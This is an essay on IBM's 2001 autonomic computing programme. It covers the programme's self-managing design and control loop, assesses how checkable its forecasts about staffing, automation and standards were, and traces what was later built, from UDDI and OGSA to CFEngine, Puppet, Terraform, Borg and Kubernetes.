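# Autonomic computing: what was forecast in 2001 and what happened

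## What IBM proposed in 2001 and how a self-managing system was meant to work

Autonomic computing is the name IBM gave in 2001 to computing systems that manage themselves according to high-level objectives that people set. Paul Horn, then IBM's director of research, took the word from the autonomic nervous system, which controls heartbeat and digestion without conscious attention. Horn wanted servers, databases and networks to install, tune, repair and defend themselves without people having to think about it, and he called on the whole computer industry to help build them. The programme was both a research agenda and a sales pitch, and IBM warned that without such systems the world would run short of people to keep its computers working.

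### The work IBM wanted to automate

Those people are operators, a group that includes system administrators, database administrators and, in later years, site reliability engineers. At the end of 2001, SAGE, a professional association for system administrators, surveyed 1,974 of them for its *2001 SAGE Salary Survey*. Fewer than one in twenty worked somewhere with a single operating system, and the average workplace had more than four. Nearly half counted security among their duties, and 46% ran networks. Full-timers averaged 47.7 hours a week. About 72% were on call at least occasionally, though only 14% got paid for it. Some 43% said their organisation had trouble filling administrator posts. Most respondents were American and about 70% belonged to one computing association, USENIX, so they were probably not a representative sample of system administrators.

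The best evidence of administrators' daily work comes from IBM's own researchers, who followed database and web administrators around large American service centres and videotaped nearly 200 hours of their work. In *Usable Autonomic Computing Systems* (2004), Barrett, Maglio and colleagues found that operators planned and rehearsed most actions before touching a production system. Production systems could go down only in narrow maintenance windows, so operators usually tried changes on a series of test systems first, and might spend a week preparing a handful of commands. In one rehearsal, a database administrator called Christine and a colleague were moving tables to a new file system with scripts they had kept from the previous time. A semicolon went missing during an edit, and the script failed partway. The two then spent a long time trying to delete a faulty table that did not exist.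 Restoring the test system to its starting point took over an hour.

Large systems were also hard to install, tune and diagnose. *The Vision of Autonomic Computing* (Kephart and Chess, 2003), which became the programme's standard statement, described teams of experts taking months to install a large business application such as SAP. Databases had hundreds of settings that affected performance, and few people knew how to adjust them. A team of programmers could spend several weeks diagnosing a serious failure, and sometimes the problem went away before anyone had explained it.

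### Why IBM blamed complexity

Horn claimed that the work of managing computer systems had replaced chip speed as the industry's main limit. The fullest version of this argument is IBM's October 2001 manifesto, *Autonomic Computing*. Processors had become 10,000 times more powerful, storage had grown by a factor of 45,000 and communication speeds by a factor of a million. Software had grown too, and some operating environments exceeded 30 million lines of code. Companies were also connecting these systems over the internet, across equipment from different makers.

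Horn concluded that there would be too few skilled people, and that even with enough of them, decisions would come too fast and involve too many variables for anyone to handle. The second argument is stronger because it holds however many operators a company can hire. Horn argued that the industry would have to build systems that were more complex inside to make things simpler for people, a remedy he admitted sounded perverse.

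Kephart and Chess had in mind good engineering with some help from control theory, machine learning and economics, and thought the goal achievable "without fully solving the AI problem". Horn also wrote that IBM, which had built the chess computer Deep Blue, did not need a better chess player or a sentient android to get past the obstacle.

The figures cited in support of this argument are rough. In *The dawning of the autonomic computing era* (2003), an overview of the initiative from inside IBM, Ganek and Corbi collected estimates that companies spent a third to a half of their computing budgets on preventing crashes or recovering from them, and that operator error caused about 40% of outages. They blamed these errors on operators having to make decisions in seconds about systems too complicated to understand. They also quoted a storage executive's rule of thumb that every dollar spent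 on storage led to nine dollars in management costs. Microsoft (2003), announcing a rival programme, estimated that 70% of computing budgets went on keeping existing systems running. These figures measure different things, and several came from companies selling products meant to solve the problem, but they all indicate that labour was a large part of the cost of computing by 2001.

### From a speech to an industry programme

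Horn first presented the idea on 8 March 2001, in a speech to the National Academy of Engineering at Harvard. The following month, IBM's server division launched Project eLiza to build self-managing servers. *IBM Aims for Self-Maintaining Servers* (Olavsrud, 2001) reported that IBM promised the project a quarter of its server research budget, along with five laboratories and hundreds of scientists. Some of the technology was already in place, such as Chipkill, memory that keeps working when one of its chips fails. eWeek's *Project eLiza Greeted with Wariness* (2001) noted that the aims were not entirely new and that some system managers had doubts about self-healing hardware.

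The manifesto followed in October. eWeek's *IBM Pushes Autonomic Computing* (2001) announced a keynote by Horn for the 15th, at a conference for technology executives in Arizona. A book chapter, *Autonomic Attributes and the Grand Challenge* (2004), reports that IBM distributed as many as 75,000 copies of the manifesto. IBM gradually replaced the eLiza name with "autonomic computing", which spread from the server division to the whole company. The papers by Kephart and Chess and by Ganek and Corbi, both published in early 2003, developed the manifesto's call for action into something closer to a design.

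Hewlett-Packard was pursuing similar ideas. It was already selling its Utility Data Center, which eWeek's *HP Aims at Data Center* described as a way to pool a data centre's resources and direct them to whichever applications needed them. In May 2003 the company grouped its efforts under the name Adaptive Enterprise (Burt, 2003, *HP Launches Adaptive Enterprise Strategy*). The package included additions to HP's management software that, according to the trade publication Datamation, would deal with faults before machines went down.

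Microsoft had announced its Dynamic Systems Initiative that March. The initiative centred on the System Definition Model, a machine-readable blueprint in which developers would specify what an application needed from the data centre. The operating system would then use the blueprint to set up the application and change it as the workload changed. Microsoft therefore started from a written description of the system, whereas IBM started from components that manage themselves.

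Some of these ideas predated IBM's proposal. Horn conceded that internet routing needed little human direction, that redundant disk arrays kept working after part of the storage was lost, and that mainframes had long diagnosed many of their own faults. Huebscher and McCann (2008), in *A survey of Autonomic Computing*, traced similar ideas to American military research, including a project begun in 2000 that fitted software with probes and gauges and used their readings to trigger changes. Kephart (2005), in *Research Challenges of Autonomic Computing*, wrote that work on self-managing servers, databases and storage was decades old by 2001, and that the main new problem was getting such components to manage themselves together.

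### The nervous system and the four properties

Horn compared a self-managing system to the human body. A person who decides to run for a train doesn't have to work out how much faster to breathe or pump blood, because the body makes those adjustments itself. Horn added that a faster heartbeat would be disastrous without matching changes in breathing and blood pressure, so self-regulation has to cover the whole body. Likewise, a storage system that manages itself does a company little good if the computers using the data remain unmanageable.

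Horn's manifesto listed eight characteristics of an autonomic system. Four of them became the standard definition:

- *Self-configuration*: the system installs and sets up its components according to policies that state what people want and leave out how to get it. A new component registers itself, and the rest of the system adjusts to its presence.
- *Self-optimisation*: the system keeps looking for ways to run faster or more cheaply, experimenting with its own settings and learning from the results.
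- *Self-healing*: the system detects, diagnoses and repairs local faults in hardware and software.
- *Self-protection*: the system defends itself against malicious attacks and against failures that cascade from one component to the next. It also uses early warnings to head off trouble.

The remaining four were more like conditions for the four main properties to work. The system had to have detailed knowledge of its own parts and its surroundings, use open standards so that different makers' equipment could cooperate, and keep its complexity out of the user's sight. Kephart and Chess expected separate product teams to build the main properties at first, and the distinctions between them to blur later into a general capacity for self-maintenance.

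### The control loop

All four rely on a control loop, which repeatedly measures a system, compares it with a target and acts on the difference, as a thermostat does. In IBM's design, software called the *autonomic manager* controls a *managed element*, which can be as small as a printer or as large as a whole application service. Sensors carry measurements from the element to the manager, and effectors carry changes back. Kephart and Chess divided the manager's work into four steps (monitor, analyze, plan and execute) around a shared store of knowledge, and engineers came to call the cycle MAPE-K.

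Suppose the managed element is a group of web servers, an example Huebscher and McCann used.

1. *Monitor.* The manager collects response times, processor load, and disk and network use.
2. *Analyse.* It compares the readings with the objective, say that pages should load within two seconds, and finds that they are taking longer.
3. *Plan.* It chooses a remedy, such as adding a server to the group.
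4. *Execute.* It makes the change through an effector, and the next round of monitoring shows whether the change helped.

All four steps draw on *knowledge*, typically a model of the managed element's structure and the policies people have given it.

A policy can take three forms, which require very different amounts of judgement from the software. A *rule* specifies an event, a condition and an action, such as adding a server when response times pass two seconds and spare servers exist. Rules take little computation to run but can conflict. If the web servers and the application servers behind them both need the last spare machine, the rules alone don't determine which gets it, and the conflict may appear only when the system is running. A *goal* specifies the desired result, and the manager has to find the actions. Goals only divide states into acceptable and unacceptable, so when no acceptable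 state is within reach, the manager has no basis for choosing the least bad one. A *utility function* solves this by giving every possible state a number, and the manager chooses the reachable state with the highest number. Kephart favoured utility functions but admitted that people find them difficult and awkward to write.

Even a simple rule can require a lot of judgement to apply. Kephart gave the example of an instruction to update the operating system's patches every four months. A human operator might delay the update because it could break other software, or because the system was too busy to take down that week. Someone would have to specify all those exceptions for an autonomic manager. Kephart and Chess also warned that self-management would reduce human errors overall but magnify the effect of any mistake people made in stating their goals.

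A control loop around one component is ordinary control engineering, but the plan for how the loops would interact was ambitious. Kephart and Chess imagined each managed element and its manager as a unit, an *autonomic element*, that would publish its abilities in a directory, look up the services it needed and negotiate terms with the suppliers, perhaps by auction. Both sides would then monitor the agreement and seek a remedy if the other broke it. An element would refuse a request that conflicted with its own goals. Much of the system's self-management was meant to emerge from these interactions, as an ant colony's behaviour emerges from interactions among ants. Kephart and Chess acknowledged that nobody yet had practical methods for designing such behaviour, or any guarantee that the system would stabilise with many components learning at once.

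### An accounting system that upgrades itself

Kephart and Chess illustrated the idea with an accounting system that installs an upgrade of five new software modules. Minutes later, automatic regression testers, which check that new software still produces correct results, find faulty output in three of them. In the paper's drawing, one sum appears as $1,102.98 in one version and $102.98 in the other. The system immediately returns to the old version to protect the accounts, before anyone knows what went wrong.

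A component called the problem determiner then looks for the cause. Three modules gave bad output, but some of them may be sound and only passing on wrong figures they received. The problem determiner therefore obtains a map of which modules depend on which others. A separate dependency analyser keeps that map current by probing the system from time to time. The problem determiner uses the map and the log files to infer which of the three modules is the root cause of the bad output.

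The problem determiner then writes a ticket with the diagnostic details and sends it to a software developer, who debugs the module and releases it for a future upgrade. Kephart and Chess described self-healing in general the same way. The system looks for an existing patch that fits its diagnosis, and if there is none it alerts a human programmer. So even a fully autonomic system would restore service itself but rely on people to fix new bugs. The example is also easier than many real failures because it has a working version to return to and a reliable test of what counts as correct, and those failures have neither.

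### Five levels of handing over control

No company was going to replace all its systems at once, so Ganek and Corbi described five levels that a company could move through gradually. They placed most organisations of the time at the lowest level. At the fourth level, called adaptive, the software works to meet service-level agreements, which specify the performance that users are promised.

| Level | What the software does | Who decides | Who acts |
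|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | Each component produces its own separate data | Staff | Staff, one component at a time |
| Managed | Management tools gather the data onto fewer consoles | Staff | Staff |
| Predictive | Finds patterns across components and recommends actions | Staff, who approve the recommendation | Staff, who initiate the action |
| Adaptive | Monitors, finds patterns and responds to them | Software, guided by service-level agreements | Software |
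| Autonomic | Manages all components together under business policies | Software; people set and alter the business objectives | Software |

The big change from the predictive to the adaptive level is that software can act without staff approval. Ganek and Corbi described an application server that keeps freezing for a few seconds and losing customers' transactions. The software compares live readings with records of past problems, determines that certain memory caches are too small, and resets them before the next freeze. The administrator gets a report afterwards. At the predictive level, the software would have recommended the change and the administrator would have had to approve it.

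People give an adaptive system technical targets, such as response time, whereas they would give an autonomic system business goals and let it derive the technical targets itself. Someone would therefore have to write those goals as policies that software can use. Ganek and Corbi acknowledged that common standards for writing such policies did not yet exist.

They expected companies to climb as the technology improved and people grew comfortable with its advice. Barrett and colleagues also recommended starting with suggestions and automating them once operators trusted them, but they worried that operators who only watched a system would stop paying close attention and lose track of what it was doing. Their workload would fall on ordinary days but rise in a crisis, when they would have to step into a complex system already in a state nobody expected.

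## The forecasts in a form that can be checked

IBM's forecasts about autonomic computing fall into three groups. Some are warnings about what would happen if companies went on managing computers as they always had, some describe computing after the programme had succeeded, and the rest concern how the industry would get there. The warnings are *conditional* forecasts, which predict an outcome only if some condition holds. An *unconditional* forecast, such as a promise to ship a feature by 2003, comes true or fails whatever else happens, so it is much easier to score.

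The main forecasts in IBM's early texts and in press coverage of its launch were these:

| Kind | Source | Forecast | Date | What would count as true | Can it be scored? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | IBM | Demand for skilled IT workers will "increase by over 100 percent in the next six years" | October 2007 | Filled and vacant jobs together double from their 2001 level | Partly: no country or baseline |
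| Warning | IBM | Supporting a billion people and millions of businesses online will take "over 200 million" IT workers | "In the next decade" | A billion users need one IT worker for every five of them | Barely: nobody can observe the number needed |
| Warning | Olavsrud | The US Department of Commerce expects a shortage of at least a million IT administrators | 2006 | A million administrator posts stand empty | Yes, with vacancy figures |
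| Success | IBM | "Over 95 percent of systems administration is fully automated" | None | Each server needs a twentieth of the human work | Only after choosing a measure |
| Success | IBM | Providers can guarantee "100 percent availability" to customers who need it | None | Providers sell the guarantee or, more strictly, never break it | Yes, on either reading |
| Success | IBM | Companies and households buy computing as they buy electricity | None | Renting from shared providers becomes common | Yes |
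| Route | IBM | An autonomic system "cannot, by definition, be a proprietary solution" | None | Successful self-managing systems rest on open standards | As a prediction, yes; as a definition, no |
| Route | *The Vision of Autonomic Computing* | Software will first gather data, then advise, then act | "Many years" | Functions arrive in that order | The order, yes; the timing, no |
| Route | *The Vision of Autonomic Computing* | The goal is achievable without fully solving AI | None | The four functions work with ordinary engineering | Partly: it depends on what counts as AI |

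### Warnings of a shortage

Horn predicted that demand for "skilled I/T workers" would double in six years, but named neither a source nor a country, which makes the prediction harder to check. That term covers programmers as well as operators. Horn counted unfilled jobs in the United States in the sentence before the prediction and turned to the whole world in the sentence after it. The most natural reading is that American demand, counting both filled jobs and vacancies, would double between October 2001 and October 2007. In a 2010 retrospective, Dobson and colleagues gave the period as five years, which would move the deadline to 2006.

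The 200 million figure combines two claims. The first, that a billion people could be online within a decade, is easy to check. The second is that supporting them would take more than 200 million IT workers, or one for every five users. Horn credited this only to "some estimates", and it is nearly untestable, because statistics show how many workers a network has, not how many it requires. If a billion people got by with far fewer, a defender of the figure could say that automation had made up the difference. A week after the manifesto's release, eWeek's *Making a Computer Take Care of Itself* (2001) reported Horn as saying that the need could pass 200 million in ten years, but in the manifesto the decade applied to the billion users.

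The Commerce Department's figure comes closest to describing operators because it covers only administrators. Tom Bradicich, chief technology officer of IBM's server group, told Olavsrud that Project eLiza was a response to that shortage. He added that companies might one day have the money to pay IT professionals and still not find any.

These warnings all take the form "without X, Y will happen", so one is proved wrong only if people do without X and Y still doesn't happen. If 2007 arrived without a shortage, that alone wouldn't show whether the cure had worked or the shortage was never coming. Anyone scoring the warnings therefore has to establish first whether the cure was adopted.

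Horn wrote that things would get worse "without new approaches", a condition so vague that almost any improvement would satisfy it, including cheaper staff abroad or more uniform machines. Kephart and Chess made the stronger claim that autonomic computing was the only option left. This claim is easier to refute, because it is false if the industry avoided the crisis by some other means.

The timing of the warnings makes them easier to test. The predicted shortages were due by 2006 or 2007, and few people inside or outside IBM expected fully autonomic systems by then. If the shortages didn't appear on schedule, complete self-management can't be the reason, though partial automation might be.

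When IBM launched eLiza, Jonathan Eunice, an analyst at Illuminata, gave a more useful version of the warning, with a scale at which managing servers by hand should fail. *Server, heal thyself* (Shankland, 2001) quoted him as saying that managing 100 servers by hand was no trouble, but that managing 4,000 or 40,000 that way was incredibly difficult. He accepted that self-managing servers would have enough power to damage themselves, but thought companies with that many servers had no alternative. A company that comfortably ran 40,000 servers by hand would refute his claim.

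Other warnings had no numbers. *Autonomic Attributes and the Grand Challenge* listed nine consequences of doing without autonomic computing or something like it, including astronomical IT budgets, damage to the health of IT staff and, last, "chaos". The chapter predicted some mixture of these, in varying severity and with no date, which makes the prediction hard to disprove.

### What success would look like

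The 95 percent and 100 percent figures come from captions to a drawing in IBM's manifesto. The drawing shows an imaginary "e-sourcing" provider, IBM's term for a company that sells computing the way a utility sells electricity, with customers ranging from large corporations to households. Home users pay about as much as they do for cable television, and some plans include free devices, so most customers never own a computer again. When local prices peak, a customer's systems might switch to a provider on the other side of the world. Horn offered the drawing as an illustration of what autonomic computing could do and put no date on it. It describes a goal more than it predicts an outcome, but later systems can still be compared with it.

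The 95% forecast can be checked by counting events or by counting labour. Software might handle 95% of routine events, such as failed disks and full file systems, while people spent nearly all their hours on the remaining 5%, which Horn expected to be the truly exceptional problems. Counting labour is a stricter test. If software did 95% of the work on each server, one administrator could look after twenty times as many servers as before. The number of administrators might still not fall, because the number of servers could also grow twentyfold.

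The availability figure is also ambiguous. Horn noted that mainframes already worked properly about 99.999% of the time, which allows roughly five minutes of downtime a year, and he wrote of *guaranteeing* 100 percent. If that means the service never goes down, a single outage would disprove the claim. But a guarantee can also be a contract under which the provider compensates customers for outages, in which case the claim comes true as soon as a provider sells one.

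Horn argued that computing utilities could not become widespread unless systems became more automated and gave providers real economies of scale. A large computing utility that people ran mostly by hand would prove this forecast wrong. Horn also proposed an overall measure of success: customers would think about their computer systems about as often as they think about their heartbeat. That would probably be impossible to score, even with a survey.

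### Claims about the route

Horn made open standards part of the definition of an autonomic system, so no event could refute his claim that such systems need them. If one company's closed product managed itself perfectly, it wouldn't count as autonomic. Ganek and Corbi called open standards the key to building autonomic systems, since most companies bought equipment from several suppliers. Events could contradict this claim.

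The standards were slow to arrive. In eWeek's *Data Centers Not Ready to Heal Themselves* (2002), Robert Morris, director of IBM's Almaden Research Center, admitted that IBM was not sure which standards groups to use. Hewlett-Packard said it would eventually conform to common standards, but it had not yet published the specifications of its Utility Data Center and hoped to profit from being first to market. IBM later submitted a common format for recording events to OASIS, a standards body. Amy Wohl, an independent analyst, told ITBusiness.ca that adoption might take time because it depended on many other companies.

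Buckley reported in *Autonomic Systems* that two Gartner analysts, Mike Chuba and Thomas Bittman, warned that IBM might get bogged down in building a complete solution for every maker's equipment while smaller rivals won with partial ones. Horn believed the goal of autonomic computing would not really be reached unless every component could share information with every other. This disagreement can be checked by looking at whether the systems that succeeded managed all of a company's equipment or only parts of it.

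The claim that progress would be gradual is hard to prove wrong unless it specifies an order. Kephart and Chess specified one, and like Ganek and Corbi's five levels, it put advice before action. A function that acted on its own without first serving as an adviser would therefore count against their forecast.

Technology & Business' *Autonomic transmission* (2003) wrongly traced the five levels to IBM's original manifesto, which had eight characteristics and no levels. Ganek and Corbi took their diagram of the levels from an IBM white paper of October 2002. Horn had written only of possible incremental paths, so the detailed levels date from the programme's second year and shouldn't be counted in the 2001 forecast.

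According to IBM's main texts, nobody had to solve AI first. Ganek and Corbi quote Irving Wladawsky-Berger, who launched eLiza, as saying in November 2001 that the answer was the right software and architecture, not "any far out AI project". But Horn also wanted managers to give systems instructions in plain language. Horn's example was to watch competitors and, if they were winning in a particular market, adjust prices and the supply chain to match. Following an instruction like that takes far more understanding than restarting a failed server. The claim about AI therefore needs a separate score for each function and for plain-language instructions, which look much the hardest to deliver without AI.

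### Dates, and the lack of them

IBM's researchers were vague about when all this would happen. Kephart and Chess said "many years", Morris told eWeek in April 2002 that it would take "quite a few years", and in July Business 2.0 (2002) estimated several years. To explain the lack of a deadline, Ganek, by then IBM's vice-president for autonomic computing, told ITBusiness.ca that IBM could set five- or ten-year deadlines but customers could not wait that long, so the company was releasing new functions quarter by quarter.

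That is a sensible way to run a product line, but it sets no deadlines. IBM reported its progress by counting features. Datamation put the total at more than 475 autonomic features in over 75 products, but that count doesn't measure how much work any of them saved. Guy Lohman, who managed autonomic computing research at Almaden, told Datamation of a fear that customers would say IBM had been talking about this four years ago and ask where the solution was.

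At least one forecast was unconditional and had a firm date. IBM planned to add features to eLiza every six months so that by 2003, according to Buckley, its servers would offer end-to-end automation, authentication and performance management for applications spread across several machines. The forecast's weak point is the phrase "end-to-end automation", which IBM could have applied to a wide range of products.

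Outside analysts were readier to give dates:

- Eunice told Shankland in April 2001 that parts of eLiza would appear that year and the next, but that full delivery would take five, eight or ten years. That means between 2006 and 2011.
- Gartner did not expect companies to consider self-healing when choosing systems until at least 2004, as Buckley reported.
- META Group, another research firm, expected companies' overall view of their systems to stay at a "monitor-only" level through 2005, with control functions emerging after that. Its analyst Herb Van Hook, whom Technology & Business quoted at length, forecast that 40% of organisations would have configuration databases by 2007. Van Hook also expected staffing ratios, such as administrators per server, to improve by 100% by 2008.
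- The large suppliers projected in 2003 that workable products would start to emerge in three to five years. Bucken (2003), in *The autonomic promise*, attached the condition "if everything falls into place".
- Nextgov's *Computer, heal thyself* (2004) cited unnamed analysts who put the technology's full blossoming five or more years away. A forecast of "five or more" years can turn out too late but never too early.

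Van Hook's forecasts are the best suited to checking, because they have numbers and dates and don't depend on anyone adopting IBM's programme. They were also much more modest than the manifesto's. A 100% improvement in staffing ratios means each administrator looks after twice as many servers, whereas software doing 95% of the work would mean twenty times as many. Van Hook expected autonomic efforts to stay fragmented indefinitely, so META agreed with Gartner about partial solutions.

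Gartner attached probabilities to some of its forecasts. It used the term "real-time infrastructure" for an idea similar to autonomic computing, in which different parts of a business share computers that are managed automatically according to policies. CIO's *Zukunft der IT-Infrastruktur* reported that Gartner called this a "10-year vision" that was inevitable and would arrive in phases through 2010, with a probability of 0.8. Gartner gave the same probability to a forecast that corporate politics would prevent companies from widely sharing their production servers through 2006. Since Gartner called real-time infrastructure inevitable, the 0.8 presumably applied to the timetable. A single miss could not refute such a forecast, because Gartner allowed for being wrong one time in five. A fair test would require counting how many of a large set of its 0.8 forecasts came true.

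Gartner's Bittman gave dates for computing as a utility, which IBM's Horn did not do in his drawing of the e-sourcing company. In iTnews' *Gartner’s “real time” enterprises to lay off millions*, Bittman predicted that large corporations would be using grid services, meaning pooled computing resources, internally by 2006, and that providers would start renting them out in 2007.

IDC, a market research firm, projected the cost of continuing as before. Kephart (2005) presented its July 2004 figures, which covered 1996 to 2008, to a software engineering conference in *Autonomic Computing Research Challenges*. In these figures, the cost of managing and administering servers grew by 10% a year, while spending on new servers grew by only 3%. The final years amount to a forecast that labour would keep taking a larger share of spending, which anyone could check against later figures that used the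 same definitions.

### What IBM said about jobs

IBM initially suggested that operators would have little left to do. Olavsrud quoted the company at the eLiza launch as saying its ultimate goal was to eliminate "most, if not all human interaction with business computers". Bradicich said computers would need less and less support from a "human caregiver", and in some cases none. But Bradicich also said IBM was working on remote management, because people would still have to deal with whatever the machines could not.

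Later statements were more reassuring about jobs. In 2005, Kephart showed a slide stamped "Wrong!" with the prediction that machines would take over all management tasks and make humans superfluous. It named HAL 9000, RoboCop and the Terminator. On the next slide, marked "Right!", machines freed administrators to manage systems at a higher level, and the model was the ship's computer from *Star Trek*. Ganek told ITBusiness.ca that database administrators would spend more time on business decisions and less on keeping systems running. Wohl thought people who feared for their jobs had misunderstood the idea, which was to give computers the work they did well and free people for work computers couldn't do.

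The sales argument, however, was that autonomic computing would cut labor costs. Ric Telford, IBM's director of autonomic computing architecture, told Technology & Business that staff and administration made up 40% of IT costs, and the magazine concluded that the full vision would reduce staff numbers. Bittman said companies could remove much of the human element from systems management, and much of the cost with it. iTnews reported his comments under its headline about laying off millions.

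The two messages are compatible if the amount of computing grows fast enough. A company could need far fewer people per server and still employ as many as before, just as telephone companies added callers faster than operators. But IBM's statements about jobs gave no numbers or dates, and were more about the kind of work administrators would do than how many administrators there would be. Kephart's second slide would still be right if a company dismissed half its administrators and gave the rest more interesting work.

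## Self-configuration: what was forecast and what was built

IBM's researchers expected the parts of a computer system, even those from different makers, to assemble themselves through the directories and negotiations that Kephart and Chess had sketched. White, Hanson and colleagues worked out the details in *An Architectural Approach to Autonomic Computing* (2004) and tried many of them in two prototypes.

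An administrator would give each component a broad instruction, such as "make yourself available as an application server", and tell it how to reach a registry. If the application server needed a database, it would query the registry, get back a list of addresses, contact each database and select the most suitable. A database could reject the request because the application server lacked authorisation or because the database had no capacity left. It could also propose different terms, such as longer delays in exchange for more transactions per second. Once the application server had everything it needed, it would add itself to the registry so that other components could find it. When all the components had done the same, the system would be complete without anyone having written a configuration file.

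Administrators would have had less direct control than they were used to. A command would reach a component as an ordinary request, and the component would have to reject any new policy that broke its existing agreements.

*The Vision of Autonomic Computing* also predicted how the links between components would change. Designers would at first specify a component's partner by its physical address, later by its name, and eventually only by its function, leaving the software to choose a partner when it needed one. Later systems can be judged by which of these stages they reached.

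### The standards that were meant to make it work

Components from different makers could cooperate like this only if they shared a directory, a way of calling each other and a format for reporting events. IBM backed a standard for each.

The directory was Universal Description, Discovery and Integration (UDDI), which Ariba, IBM and Microsoft introduced in 2000. Companies used it to list their *web services*, programs that other programs can call over a network, with the addresses and protocols for reaching them. IBM, Microsoft and SAP ran a public registry that grew to more than 50,000 entries but closed it on 12 January 2006. Their FAQ, OASIS's *UDDI Business Registry Shutdown and Transition*, presented the registry as a demonstration that had "met and far exceeded" its goal. Computerwoche's *Microsoft, IBM, SAP discontinue UDDI registry effort* noted that people had long questioned UDDI's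 success.

Microsoft's blog post *Shutdown of UDDI Public Registry* (2005) gave a franker account. Anyone could publish an entry, but nobody funded the registry directly, checked the entries or removed dead ones, so much of the data was poor. Poor data would have been a serious problem for autonomic components. A programmer can notice that a listing looks abandoned, but a component choosing its own supplier needs some way to tell which listings to trust, which Kephart and Chess had named as one of the unsolved problems.

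UDDI lasted longer inside companies, where somebody was responsible for the entries. Microsoft included it in Windows Server 2003. The OASIS UDDI committee voted in late 2007 to finish its work, and when OASIS closed the committee, Clark's *Closure of OASIS UDDI Specification TC* described the standards as still in wide use. An open-source version, the Apache Software Foundation's *Apache jUDDI*, continued until February 2023.

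The second standard, the Open Grid Services Architecture (OGSA), came from *grid computing*, which pools computers belonging to different organisations. It was a framework for creating, naming and finding services across a network. Ganek and Corbi hoped that autonomic components would interact through it, since the industry had no accepted standard for sensors and effectors. Foster, Kishimoto and colleagues (2005) wrote *The Open Grid Services Architecture, Version 1.0* with contributors from IBM, Hewlett-Packard, Intel and Hitachi, but the document was informational and defined no standards. The detailed rules were in a lower layer, the Open Grid Services Infrastructure, released in July 2003. *From OGSI to WS-Resource Framework* explains how its designers soon reworked that layer into another specification.

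Neither version spread widely. In *The History of the Grid* (2022), Foster and Kesselman blamed poor support in programming tools, industry politics and disappointment with web services in general. They concluded that the specifications, including OGSA, which Foster had edited, were "too ambitious, requiring buy-in from too many people for success". They also complained that researchers had written many later grid standards because their contracts required it, even though nobody needed the systems to work together. The Globus Toolkit, the best-known grid software, lost general support in January 2018, although Vasiliadis (2017), in *Support for Open Source Globus Toolkit Ends January 2018*, reported that the team's hosted service was still growing.

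Several grid start-ups tried to build markets where organisations with spare computing capacity could sell it to those that needed more. They expected many sellers and prices set by the market. Foster and Kesselman reported that the start-ups failed and that a few large cloud companies came to sell capacity instead, mostly at fixed prices, though Amazon also ran a "spot market" for unused machines. Kephart and Chess had counted a take-it-or-leave-it price as a simple form of negotiation, so fixed-price cloud services match their forecast only in its simplest form.

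The third standard, Common Base Event, was an XML format for reporting events. Without a common format, software that compares a database's log with a web server's has to translate both first. According to ITBusiness.ca, IBM's Toronto laboratory wrote a Generic Log Adapter to convert existing logs, and in 2004 IBM joined Fujitsu in backing a related format, part of a standard called Web Services Distributed Management (WSDM). Cover Pages reported that the WSDM format was meant to make it easier to connect events from different products.

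In 2010 Chan, of IBM Canada, proposed closing the open-source project that housed the log adapter and WSDM tools. *Archiving the Eclipse Test & Performance Tools Platform Monitoring Tools sub-Project* gave "lack of interest and investment" as one reason. IBM later marked the format as deprecated, meaning customers should stop relying on it, in *The Common Event Infrastructure and Common Base Events (deprecated)*. IBM's *Configuring Common Event Infrastructure (deprecated)* states that the software carrying these events was off by default in version 8.5.6 of its Business Process Manager.

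Horn had said that autonomic systems would need open standards. All three of these efforts were open and backed by large companies, so openness was not enough.

### Writing down the result

The approach that did spread dates from 1993, eight years before IBM's manifesto. That year Mark Burgess, a physicist at the University of Oslo, wrote CFEngine to maintain Unix workstations that had each needed their own scripts. An administrator described how the machines should be configured, and a program on each machine compared the description with what it found and corrected any differences.

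An ordinary script is a list of actions, so a script that adds a line to a file will add it again if run twice. A CFEngine rule specifies that the file should contain the line, and the program adds it only if it is missing. Administrators can therefore run the program as often as they like, even on machines in different conditions, and the machines should all end up in the same state. Burgess called this property *convergence*.

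Luke Kanies, an administrator who had worked with CFEngine, released Puppet in 2005. A Puppet description might require a time-keeping program to be installed and running, and its settings file to have certain contents. By default, each machine checks in with a central server every 30 minutes and makes whatever changes it needs. If the program has to restart when its settings change, the administrator must include that in the description, whereas IBM's components were meant to work out such relationships themselves.

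Cloud computing let a program order a server or a network, so engineers could describe the machines in the same way. They began keeping these descriptions in the systems they used for program code, where colleagues could review a change and reverse it if it went wrong, a practice that became known as *infrastructure as code*. Terraform, a popular tool that HashiCorp released in 2014, compares the description with its record of what exists, lists the changes it would make and by default waits for a person to approve them.

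Kephart and Chess predicted that software would first advise people and only later act on its own. Configuration tools did not consistently follow this order. CFEngine was changing machines without human approval in the 1990s, and Terraform brought back the approval step two decades later, when one mistaken change could delete a company's servers.

### From single machines to whole clusters

CFEngine and Puppet mostly configure machines that somebody has already assigned to a job. Google's Borg also assigns jobs to machines. Verma and colleagues described it in *Large-scale cluster management at Google with Borg* (2015), after Google had used it internally for about a decade. A typical Borg installation had around 10,000 machines. An engineer submits a file stating which program to run, how many copies, and how much processor time and memory each copy needs. Borg finds machines with enough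 free capacity and starts the copies. It also records each copy's location under a stable name, so that other programs can find the copy after it moves.

Borg's configuration files could specify about 230 parameters, and Verma and colleagues acknowledged that catering to expert users had made Borg harder for casual users to work with.

In 2014, Google released Kubernetes, an open-source system based on its experience with Borg. Kubernetes runs programs in *containers*, standard packages that hold a program and the supporting software it needs. It stores a declared state for everything it manages, and programs called *controllers* repeatedly compare that state with what is running, a process engineers call *reconciliation*.

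Suppose an online shop has declared that five copies of its checkout program should run, but only three are running.

1. A controller counts the copies labelled as belonging to the checkout program and finds three.
2. It subtracts three from five and creates records for two more copies.
3. A scheduler assigns each new copy to a machine with enough free processor time and memory. If no machine has room, the copy waits.
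4. Software on the chosen machines starts the two copies and reports that they are running.
5. The controller counts again, finds five and does nothing.

If someone then starts a sixth copy by hand with the same label, the controller will remove one. The cycle has the same four steps as IBM's control loop, but the analysis is a subtraction and the plan is nearly always the same, so neither requires solving AI. The controller acts on the current number of copies and needs no record of how the two missing copies were lost, so it can resume after a crash of its own.

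The loop maintains the declared number just as reliably when that number is wrong. Suppose five copies can handle 1,000 requests a second and a sale brings in 1,500. The controller still finds all five copies running and changes nothing, while a third of the requests wait or fail. Automatic scaling can raise the declared number, but somebody has to set its limits. If an engineer types 0 instead of 5, Kubernetes will shut down the checkout. If the engineer types 50, it will try to start 45 more copies, which may take up room that other programs need.

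Kephart and Chess foresaw this problem and wanted autonomic systems to run extra checks on implausible or dangerous goals. Kubernetes rejects a negative number of copies, but it has to accept zero because people use zero to turn programs off. Companies can add their own quotas and rules, but someone has to write those correctly too.

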